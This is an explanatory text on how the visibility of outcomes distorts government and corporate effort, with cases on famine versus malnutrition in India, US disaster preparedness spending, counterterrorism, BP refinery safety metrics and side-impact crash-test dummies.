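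India has been very successful at preventing famine since independence, but much less successful at preventing chronic hunger. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in 1982 that any Indian government keen to stay in power had to avoid famines, but that the persistent hunger of a third of the rural population had remained an amazingly "tame" issue. Famines killed about 70 million people in the twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 of them in democracies. Malnutrition kills many more people than famine does, and in 1989 Sen and Jean Drèze compared its toll to 300 jumbo jets crashing every day with no survivors.

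Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, argue that *visibility* links India's success in preventing famine to its failure to prevent malnutrition. By visibility they mean how well outsiders can judge the competence of those responsible from an observed result. A result can have low visibility because it is hard to observe. Deaths from malnutrition, for example, are scattered and continuous, while famine deaths are concentrated in one place and a few months. An easily observed result can also have low visibility if too many other things affect it. Anyone can look up a literacy rate, but it depends on parents and teachers as well as ministers, so voters cannot tell how much credit or blame the government deserves.

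### How voters infer competence from results

In Mani and Mukand's model, a government provides two public goods, A and B. The result for each is

z = τ + e + ε,

where τ (tau) is the government's competence, e is the effort and money it puts into that good, and ε (epsilon) is luck, which covers everything else. Competence is the same for both goods, and not even the government knows exactly how competent it is. Luck averages zero but varies less for the more visible good, A. Voters see the two results, but not what produced them.

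At the election, voters are choosing a government for the next term, so they want to know τ, the current government's competence. They subtract the effort they expect the government to have made from each result, which leaves two noisy readings of τ. Suppose that luck has a variance of 1 for A and 4 for B. The best weights are proportional to each reading's *precision*, h, which is one divided by the variance. The precisions here are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate has an error variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. A simple average of the two readings would have an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the error variance of 1 from ignoring B.

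Voters also have a prior belief about how competent politicians usually are, with an average of τ₀ and a precision of h₀. Their full estimate is

(h₀τ₀ + hA(zA − expected effort on A) + hB(zB − expected effort on B)) / (h₀ + hA + hB).

One more unit of effort on A therefore raises the estimate by hA/(h₀ + hA + hB), and one more unit on B raises it by hB/(h₀ + hA + hB). Let S be the value to the government of one more unit of estimated competence. The government adds effort to each good until the electoral gain, S times the increase in the estimate, equals the cost of the last unit. Dividing one condition by the other gives

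marginal cost of A / marginal cost of B = hA / hB.

This equation does not include the value that voters place on each good. A planner who cared only about voters' welfare would set the ratio of marginal costs equal to the ratio of those values instead.

If the cost of effort is ½(eA² + eB²), the marginal cost of each good equals the effort put into it. With variances of 1 and 4, the government puts four times as much effort into A as into B, even if A does not benefit voters.

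Voters expect the extra effort on A and allow for it, so on average it does not improve the government's reputation. But a government that cut back would produce worse results than voters expected and look incompetent, so it has to keep up the effort.

A good's visibility can also matter more than the number of voters who care about it. In one extension, each of two groups of voters cares about only one good and can observe only that one. With the same variances, the government favours the more visible good as long as the voters who care about it make up more than a fifth of the electorate.

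### Why more democracy can widen the gap

Mani and Mukand represent the degree of democracy by the probability that the government has to face an election. A higher probability raises S because reputation matters more. The table continues the example with a prior precision of 1.

| Electoral stakes S | Effort on visible good A | Effort on less visible good B | Total effort | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
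| 0 (no election) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Elections make this government work harder on both goods, but they also widen the gap between them. If the goods compete for the same money, the neglected good can do worse. If we add the interaction term γeAeB to the cost, as in the earlier model with two tasks, and set γ to 0.25, the government puts no effort into B at any level of S. Mani and Mukand prove that total effort rises with democracy. Their proof that the gap widens assumes that the goods compete and that the cost of extra effort on the visible good does not rise too steeply.

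This result does not hold everywhere, since highly democratic countries do not generally neglect health and education. Mani and Mukand account for this by assuming instead that effort on the less visible good achieves more when the government is competent. The same country could then settle into either of two patterns, depending on what voters expect. If they expect little effort on malnutrition, they will put any improvement down to luck or a good harvest, so the government gains nothing by trying and their low expectations come true. If they expect a serious effort, they take a good result as a sign of competence, and the government gains by trying.

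In a weak democracy stuck in the low-effort pattern, more electoral competition at first makes the government work harder only on the visible good. Beyond some point, the stakes are high enough that it works on the less visible good too, and the gap between the two begins to narrow. Campaigns that raise voters' expectations could have the same effect. This may help to explain why Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala, where people expect good social services, have done much better on health and literacy than most of India.

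Mani and Mukand illustrate their theory with cases rather than test it. They do cite a cross-country study by Varun Gauri and Peyvand Khaleghian, which suggests that democracies have lower immunisation coverage than autocracies.

An employer who saw workers neglecting unmeasured tasks could weaken the bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But voters can only keep a government or dismiss it, so the incentive they give it is always strong. Swank and Visser (2003) make the same point in *Do Elections Lead to Informed Public Decisions?* and apply it to policy design. In their model, voters see whether a government has launched a project but only sometimes learn how it turned out. If it launches nothing, they cannot tell whether it examined a bad idea and dropped it or never had an idea. They punish inaction because rewarding it would also reward idleness. A government that cares mainly about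 re-election then has no reason to examine its own project, since bad news could only lose it votes.

Dewatripont and Seabright (2010), in *Rational Crowd-Pleasing and Democratic Accountability*, reach a similar conclusion about waste. In their account, voters know that some of the projects they reward are poor value, but accept this because a politician who launches projects has at least been looking for them. They point out that politicians tend to seek national publicity for expensive projects, whereas a politician doing a discreet favour for a special interest would avoid publicity.

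Both papers consider outside scrutiny as a possible remedy. Swank and Visser note that many democracies keep the bodies that collect policy information, such as the US Census Bureau, somewhat independent of politicians. Dewatripont and Seabright are more cautious about auditors, because a politician who expects an auditor to stop the worst projects has less reason to check projects first.

### Relief and preparedness in American counties

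Protection against natural disasters is a good test of these ideas, because governments can spend money before a disaster or after it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) collected county-level data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes for the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending was mostly payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defences, training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

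Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The imbalance grew over time:

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person, excluding firefighter grants | Preparedness per person, including them |
|---|---|---|---|
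| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

The last column includes a fire department grant programme that grew quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mostly to prepare for terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra estimated how voters responded to disaster spending by comparing each county with itself at other elections and removing national swings. The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and most estimates of its effect were slightly negative.

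Presidents' spending was consistent with these incentives. Relief spending rose with damage, as it should, but it also rose by 1.8% for each extra percentage point of a county's vote that the president's party had won at the previous election. Preparedness spending did not depend significantly on either damage or vote share.

The neglect appears to have been expensive. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. They converted this into a return in three steps:

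1. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
2. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
3. Dividing one by the other gives a saving of $7.37 for each dollar spent.

This figure covers only one cycle, but a levee lasts longer. Assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, they estimate that a dollar of preparedness is worth about $15 in total. At that rate, spending an extra $1 per person would have cost $291 million and brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

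The $15 figure is much less certain than it looks. The estimate's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the saving in a single cycle. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, and a government that has already built the most urgent defences will get less from the next one. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge this, and they do not claim to know the ideal balance between relief and preparedness. Even if the return were far below $15, preparedness would still be good value, and voters were not rewarding it.

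### Is visibility the reason?

Healy and Malhotra's results fit Mani and Mukand's theory, but they also fit other explanations. Voters can't see the flood that a levee prevented, so they have nothing to compare with what happened. They may also be short-sighted, credit an old project to the wrong president, or prefer to receive money directly.

Healy and Malhotra found evidence against some of these explanations. Voters ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over whom to credit is unlikely to be the main cause. They responded about as much to relief spread over three years as to relief in the final year, which counts against one kind of short-sightedness. The clearest result was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris.

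This could mean that voters care about private benefits rather than visibility, or that they respond to cheques because few government actions are as visible. The recipient knows exactly what a cheque is worth and who sent it. The data cannot separate these explanations, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. A simple version of the visibility theory predicts that voters would notice the largest preparedness projects, but Healy and Malhotra found no sign that they did. They had no data on media coverage, which may matter more than a project's size.

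A disaster can make preparedness visible to voters for a while. Experts had warned about the levees in California's Central Valley before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, but Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control only after the storm, with 64% in favour. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller, but public concern had evidently fallen. A project to improve the city's flood defences, which followed a hurricane in 1965, was due for completion in 1978 and was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

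Governments can also try to publicise preparedness. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in deciding how to prepare. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways.

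Surveys provide stronger evidence that voters would reward prevention if they saw it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid-19, produced similar results.

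Gilens and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. This appears to contradict Healy and Malhotra, but people in the survey knew exactly what the governor had done, which real voters seldom do. If both results are right, voters want prevention but do not notice who provides it.

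People can favour prevention in a survey because their answers have no consequences for them. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for real votes and found 11 disaster-prevention proposals that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals put to them in this way over a similar period. The sample is small, and supporters may have timed some of the votes to follow a disaster. But a referendum removes the problem in Mani and Mukand's model, because voters decide on the flood defence directly instead of inferring a government's competence from its results.

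Politicians may also misread what voters want. State legislators typically believe that the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness, but research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found the public equally interested in both, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Legislators who think voters care more about relief have little reason to publicise their work on prevention, so voters don't see it.

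### Reasons to distrust prevention

Voters may have good reasons for not rewarding prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who do not know politicians' motives. These voters are certain that the government spends less on prevention than would be good for them, yet they re-elect it at very high rates and would punish a government that spent more.

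An honest politician who takes floods seriously may want a large budget for prevention work that nobody can check, but so may a corrupt one. If voters think corruption is a likely enough explanation, a big increase in prevention spending damages the politician's reputation. Honest politicians who understand this will limit such spending. In Mani and Mukand's model, a government gains little from prevention because voters can't easily see it, whereas here the government can lose by it.

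An experiment supports the idea that people respond to such motives. In *Who Do You Trust?*, players could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster, and a leader who knew the cost of prevention could exaggerate it. When the rules let leaders profit from excess contributions, the other players trusted them less and gave less. UConn Today describes the players as students in groups of five playing for real money. People may not vote the way they reason in a small game with clear rules.

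Gilens and colleagues found only limited support for this explanation. They offered respondents ten reasons for putting relief first, including the risk that officials would misuse prevention funds, and respondents found several of the others more persuasive. But people can believe in prevention and still doubt a particular politician's plan for it. These voters would need audits or some other assurance that the money is achieving what the politician promised, whereas publicity might be enough for voters who merely fail to notice prevention.

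Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) notes that responsibility for disasters in the United States is moving back towards state and local governments. This could make prevention more or less visible to voters. A town's residents may notice a new flood barrier more easily than a line in the federal budget. But if federal, state and local governments all share the work, voters will learn less from a flood about the competence of any one of them, and in Mani and Mukand's model each would have less reason to prevent it.

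### Visible and secret counterterrorism

After September 11, the American government invested heavily in preventing attacks on passenger jets, while spending per person on preparing for natural disasters fell to a third of its previous level. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the new priority on terrorism. They contrast flood defences with airport security, which is highly visible, and suggest that politicians may have given airport security too much attention.

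*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) presents a model in which a government divides counterterrorism spending between measures that voters can observe, such as screening passengers, and general work that they cannot, such as infiltrating a terrorist group. Each observable measure guards against one method of attack, while general work helps against all methods. Because voters can give credit only for what they see, a government under electoral pressure in the model spends more on observable measures than would be best for security.

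The distortion is worse when attackers have many methods to choose from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most harmful method would do 10 units of damage and the next most harmful 9. A perfect guard against the worst method prevents only 1 unit of damage, because the attackers switch to the next. Intelligence work that stops a fifth of all plots, whatever the method, prevents 2 units. If the attackers had only one method, the guard would prevent all 10 units and the intelligence work would still prevent 2. Switching therefore makes the guard less valuable, but the guard still appeals to voters because they can see it more easily than the intelligence work.

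Bueno de Mesquita finds that the problem is also severe when a government cares less about terrorism than voters do, or more about enriching itself. One remedy he proposes is for voters to make re-election more valuable to the government, for example by demanding less of it in other areas. In Mani and Mukand's model, by contrast, higher stakes tend to widen the gap. The results presumably differ because a successful attack is itself very visible, so a government with more to lose from one has a stronger reason to do the secret work as well.

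The theory is hard to test because researchers cannot easily count secret work or attacks that never took place. Even with a visible measure such as airport screening, passengers see the queues, machines and uniforms but not how often screeners miss a prohibited item. Government inspectors can measure this with covert tests, which are an independent check as long as the screeners do not know when to expect them. If voters reward a government for the screening they can see, it has no electoral reason to improve the detection rate unless somebody publishes it.

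Screening with a poor detection rate would still be of some use, because an attacker who faces even a moderate chance of being caught may give up or choose a less harmful method. In the example above, that switch would have some value. Deterrence depends on attackers knowing about the measure, so some protection has to be visible to work. The features of such measures that impress voters may largely be the same ones that protect them.

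Visible security can also reassure people, which has some value in itself because fear is unpleasant and may keep them away from safe places. But screeners who miss most of what they are looking for may reassure people as much as effective ones do, and that reassurance can reduce public pressure to find out whether the screening works.

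## Injury rates and major accidents at BP

The directors of an oil company can read the injury figures for each refinery, but they cannot see whether a pipe is corroded inside. An injury rate is a *safety artefact*, a countable product of safety work, like a certificate, a test result or a safety document. Preventing explosions depends on *engineering quality*, which is how well people design, build, maintain and operate a system to prevent harm, whether or not outsiders can see it.

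For about half a century American companies have measured safety mainly by the total recordable incident rate:

rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 1.0 means one injury a year for every hundred people. An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*). Federal law requires employers to record these injuries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, has used injury rates to decide which sites to inspect, and customers commonly ask contractors for their rate before hiring them. Many companies also tie managers' pay to the rate.

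The injury rate mostly reflects *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes that usually hurt one person at a time. *Process safety* means keeping flammable and toxic materials contained, which depends on sound pipes, accurate instruments, working alarms and trained operators. Process safety failures are rare but can kill many people at once.

### The Texas City explosion

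On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed what happened in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

While restarting a unit after maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 pm the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet because nobody had calibrated the level transmitter for that liquid at its working temperature. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. Managers knew before the restart that the transmitter and the glass were faulty.

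The tower overflowed into a drum with an open stack. The drum was a 1950s design, and BP had never connected it to a flare to burn off escaping vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as little as 121 feet from the drum.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that they had achieved their "best ever" recordable injury rate, the usual measure of safety. The rate excluded deaths, including those of three workers at the refinery in 2004. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

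Other evidence suggested that the refinery was dangerous. Releases of material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, although better reporting could explain some of the increase. A study for BP in 2002 rated personal safety as excellent but warned of "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". A follow-up study attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of budget cuts, including a 41% fall in maintenance spending during the 1990s. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

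Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to fixing breakdowns. An industry benchmark showed that the refinery was spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so managers set a goal of cutting that spending by 25%. Such comparisons make a refinery look inefficient when it is repairing years of neglect.

### How a good injury rate misled BP

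After the accident, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel found that personal safety had improved, but that this gave BP false confidence about the risk of a major accident.

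After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP told the British safety regulator that figures for days away from work could obscure other problems and "provide a false sense of security". Yet a senior safety manager told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that BP executives had later considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

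Under the refinery's bonus scheme, costs determined 50% of the bonus and safety 10%, and in 2003–04 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Until 2003 the formula had also included the share of process-safety tasks, such as carrying out audit recommendations, that the refinery completed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula.

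This looks like effort diversion, since people did less of a task once it stopped counting. But this is only one site, and budget cuts and frequent management changes could also have slowed the work. Some of the work counted in the earlier 95% may have been done only on paper. The consultants who surveyed employees found a "check the box" habit, in which people marked a safety task as done and then forgot about the risk.

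Costs counted five times as much as safety in the bonus formula, so the pressure to save money probably took more effort away from maintenance than the injury rate did. The injury rate did harm mainly because it reassured the people who could have reversed the cuts. The Baker Panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and investigators who read 30,000 documents from any large refinery would probably find some alarming ones. But the Baker Panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, not just the one that had exploded, so its criticism does not depend on one disaster. This also suggests that a refinery can operate for years with such weaknesses without a major accident, which makes the weaknesses easy to tolerate.

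### Deepwater Horizon

BP also operated the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work.

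A year later Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It based this claim on its recordable injury rate and its "total potential severity rate". Barr (2011) pointed out in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that these statistics ignored the deaths. Safety accounted for a quarter of executives' cash bonuses, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). Doig (2011) reports in *Transocean Execs Land Fat Safety Bonuses* that they received two-thirds of the safety portion.

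Including the deaths would have changed the injury rate very little. In 2009 Transocean reported a rate of 0.77. At a company with 20,000 full-time workers, that means 154 injuries a year. Adding the nine deaths would raise the rate to only 0.82, because the formula gives a death in an explosion the same weight as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean also averaged its figures over more than a hundred rigs, so a disaster on one had little effect on the overall rate.

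Transocean's pay committee could have used its own judgement. According to correspondence with the financial regulator published by Transocean (2011), the committee had withheld bonuses for 2008 and 2009 because of deaths in those years. Four employees died in 2009, a year with a "best-ever" injury rate. The regulator asked why the committee had then paid safety bonuses for 2010, and Transocean agreed to expand its explanation. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* records that executives received 44.8% of their target bonus overall that year, so the committee did not treat 2010 as a success in every respect.

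### Chance and under-reporting

The injury rate is often a weak measure even of personal safety, because most companies have too few injuries for a reliable estimate. Suppose a company records five injuries in a million hours of work, a rate of 1.0. If injuries happen independently, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3. The table shows how many hours of work it takes to narrow this range.

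| Hours worked | Full-time workers for a year | Injuries at a rate of 1.0 | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 1 million | 500 | 5 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 50 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 300 million | 150,000 | 1,500 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

A customer who chooses between small contractors by their injury rates therefore relies heavily on luck. Take two firms with 100 workers each and underlying rates of 1.0 and 2.0. In any one year, the more dangerous firm has about a 39% chance of matching or beating the safer firm's record.

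In a 2020 version of their paper, Hallowell and colleagues examined 17 years of data covering more than a trillion hours of work. They concluded that the occurrence of recordable injuries is "almost entirely random", and that comparing companies, projects or teams by their rates is invalid in nearly every practical case. According to ENR's *Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Measuring Jobsite Safety*, a company should not report its rate even to one decimal place unless it has at least 300 million hours of data. This is because the uncertainty shrinks to 0.05 either way only at about that size, as the last row of the table shows.

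"Random" here means that luck affects the injury count from year to year, as it does with accidental deaths in Chinese provinces, even though people can still prevent injuries. When managers receive a bonus because the injury rate fell from 1.2 to 0.8, the fall may be due to good work or to luck, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the figure alone.

Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible link between the injury rate and deaths. This contradicts a popular theory that preventing minor injuries also prevents fatal ones. Deaths are so rare that a weak link at any one company can't be ruled out. But the finding is consistent with what happened at Texas City, where the causes of minor injuries had little in common with the causes of the explosion.

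All of this assumes honest reporting. A bonus for a low rate also rewards employees for keeping quiet about an injury, and managers for limiting treatment to first aid so that the injury goes unrecorded. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists under-reporting and "case management", the handling of injuries after they happen, among the rate's flaws. BP's own investigators wrote after a fire at Texas City in 2004 that its incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes", and according to the 2005 safety plan, people were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. Neither document shows how many injuries went unreported or how much the bonuses contributed. Minor injuries are presumably easier to hide than deaths, though the Chinese provinces whose death totals stopped just below their ceilings may have adjusted even those figures.

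### The case for counting injuries

Injury rates do measure harm to people. Most workplace accidents are simple, such as falls, and process-safety work does little to prevent them. One of the three workers who died at Texas City in 2004 was a contractor who fell inside a tower. A company that stopped counting such accidents because they do not predict explosions would be neglecting personal safety, as BP neglected process safety.

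The statistical objections also weaken as the number of hours worked grows. With tens of millions of hours, a steady fall in the injury rate over several years is unlikely to be luck, and a whole industry's rate can show whether work is becoming safer, if reporting habits stay the same. The rate is least useful for judging a single site or contractor over a single year, which is what companies rely on it for most.

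Inspecting sites with high injury rates is reasonable for hazards that injure people often, such as unguarded machines. But the Chemical Safety Board found that this practice had drawn OSHA's attention away from plants where accidents were rare but could be catastrophic. OSHA had inspected Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the danger of a major explosion. After the accident, it found 301 serious violations there and fined BP $21 million, its largest fine until then.

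### Process-safety indicators

Companies cannot judge process safety by counting explosions. A refinery with a 2% chance of a disaster each year has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and by then its managers may believe the risk is under control. The Baker Panel therefore recommended combining *lagging indicators*, which count failures such as leaks, with *leading indicators*, which track the work that prevents them, such as inspections. It asked BP to develop a common set of indicators with regulators, unions and the rest of the industry.

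The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published such a set in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers, and companies are meant to publish figures for the top two and use the others internally. The right-hand column of the table lists ways each tier might go wrong.

| Tier | What companies count | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences, or above a set amount within an hour | Engineers estimate the size of a leak and may choose a low estimate near the cut-off |
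| 2 | Smaller releases | Staff may not report a leak that caused no damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a tower filled beyond its safe limit | Managers may set generous limits or fail to record breaches |
| 4 | Upkeep of safety systems, such as inspections done on time | Staff may tick off unfinished work or postpone due dates |

These indicators could have revealed the danger at Texas City. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. A tier 3 count of these events would have shown that the tower was routinely overfilled, as it was to an extreme degree before the explosion.

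But process-safety indicators are also countable outputs, and the Baker Panel found that BP's figures for overdue inspections were already unreliable. At the end of 2005, the Whiting refinery in Indiana had either 250 or 51,870 overdue pipe inspections, depending on whether one counted piping systems or the points where inspectors measure pipe thickness. Carson counted systems and Toledo counted points, so nobody could compare their figures. By mid-2006, Whiting's backlog of points had fallen to 4,060. BP had decided that many of the points did not need measuring, so part of the fall probably came from removing entries, perhaps rightly, as with English hospital waiting lists.

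At Cherry Point, in Washington State, BP's figures showed almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes overdue for inspection. The panel did not accuse anyone of altering the data. At Texas City, the maintenance software let staff close unfinished jobs.

The consultants' visits provided an independent check, which the injury rate had never had, but they covered only a sample of equipment. Bonuses based on such inspections would be harder to game than bonuses based on a refinery's own count of completed work, though managers might still prepare for an inspection they expected.

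Leaving the indicators out of bonuses would not solve the problem either. BP had the leak counts for Texas City, and in August 2004 the refinery's process-safety manager told colleagues that the site accounted for over 90% of the company's refining losses from process-safety failures that year, but no large change followed. A measure can help prevent accidents only if executives act on it, and once they do, their staff have a reason to improve the figure.

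### What companies measure now

*The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), by the Chemical Safety Board, reviews what the industry has done since the explosion and discusses Texas City in connection with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo. In 2005 Toledo had reported 99 leaks, more than five times as many as Carson, Cherry Point or Whiting. The count was at least a warning about the right kind of hazard, but the refinery had many years to change before the fire, so this does not show that the count predicted it.

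The injury rate remains the main measure in construction, according to Exponent. Some companies that work with dangerous equipment are looking for alternatives. INGAA's *Implementation of LSI* (2024), a guide from an American gas pipeline trade association, introduces a different indicator and reprints the paper by Hallowell and colleagues as an appendix.

CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, a list from a research alliance at the University of Colorado, includes a measure that weights injuries by severity and another called the high-energy control assessment. In this assessment, observers look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load, and record how many have a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake. Managers get far more observations this way than by counting injuries, so chance affects the result less. But the result depends on which jobs the observers visit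 and how strictly they judge safeguards. An observer watching a crane also would not notice a badly calibrated transmitter on a nearby tower.

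## Cars designed to pass a crash test

A crash test measures engineering quality more directly than an injury rate does. Engineers wreck a real car and measure the forces on a dummy inside it, so a manufacturer cannot earn a good result with paperwork. But each test covers one kind of crash at one speed, with dummies of one or two sizes. Researchers can compare the results with records of real crashes, which involve people of every size, to measure what a test improved and what it left out.

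### A dummy from the 1960s

In 1994 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to require new cars to protect a dummy in a side-impact test. The agency had built the dummy cheaply from parts of an older one used in frontal tests, so it had the dimensions of an average American man of the 1960s, 5 feet 8 inches tall and 169 pounds, as Wu (2022) explains in a doctoral thesis at MIT. By 1994 almost half of licensed drivers were women, and the average man weighed about 182 pounds.

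People Wu interviewed said regulators had set the legal minimum low enough for essentially every car to pass. The stronger incentive came from NHTSA's safety ratings, which from 1996 included a higher-speed version of the same test. Manufacturers could then compete for buyers on how well their cars protected the dummy.

*Measurement for Dummies?* (Wu, 2025), the published version of the study, examined who benefited, using data on more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007. Federal researchers had recorded the height and weight of the people involved, which police reports usually omit.

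The method in Wu's thesis relies on the timing of redesigns. Carmakers typically give a model a major redesign every four or five years. Some models were due for one just after the rule arrived, while others had just had one, so their makers could not respond for years. Wu compared deaths in side crashes between models redesigned since the rule and models that had not been, adjusting for lasting differences between models and for the circumstances of each crash.

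The risk of death fell by about 44% overall. It fell by about 72% for people close to the dummy in height and weight, and by about 41% for everyone else, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*. In the thesis, "close" meant within roughly 5 cm and 9 kg. Both men and women of about the dummy's size received the extra benefit, so it depended on size rather than sex, although fewer women are that size.

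Defenders of the rule can point out that people who did not resemble the dummy also became much safer. If dummy-sized people made up about a tenth of the original deaths, a 72% fall among them and a 41% fall among everyone else would produce the overall fall of 44%. On that rough estimate, more than four-fifths of the people the rule saved were not the dummy's size. A regulator who had waited for a more representative dummy would have given up those gains in the meantime.

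### Motive and ability

Companies responded to the rule in very different ways. Wu sorted them by two characteristics:

- *Commitment to safety.* When a company learned of a safety problem in one of its models, did it act before the government ordered a recall, or wait for the order?
- *Ability to test.* How often did the company's patents cite scientific research on measurement and testing? Wu used nearly 4,000 car-related patents issued before 1994, so the rule itself could not have influenced them.

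Companies with both characteristics cut deaths by about 54% across all body sizes. Companies with neither cut deaths by about 63% among people the size of the crash-test dummy, but showed no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. If those companies did nothing for other people, and a tenth of the deaths in their cars were of dummy-sized people, they prevented only about 6% of deaths. So the argument that a narrow response still saves many lives is much stronger for the rule as a whole than for the companies that responded most narrowly.

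In the earlier model with two tasks, an agent who cares about the job supplies some uncounted quality without reward. Wu's measure of commitment plays a similar role, but the model assumes that the agent knows how to improve both tasks. A carmaker that has never tested with other body sizes may not know whether a stiffer door protects a small woman. The thesis, which used different measures, suggests that good intentions were not enough. Companies that wrote a lot about safety in their annual reports but held few safety patents still improved protection far more for dummy-sized people than for others.

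To pass the test, companies without a habit of testing relied on steel reinforcement and thicker padding, which added about 39 pounds to a car and lowered its fuel economy by about one mile per gallon, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Companies that were better at measurement mostly avoided the extra weight. Wu suggests they could quantify the benefits of lighter, more advanced materials and so justify the higher research costs. The 39-pound figure may not be specific to the first group, since the thesis gives it as the average for all redesigned cars.

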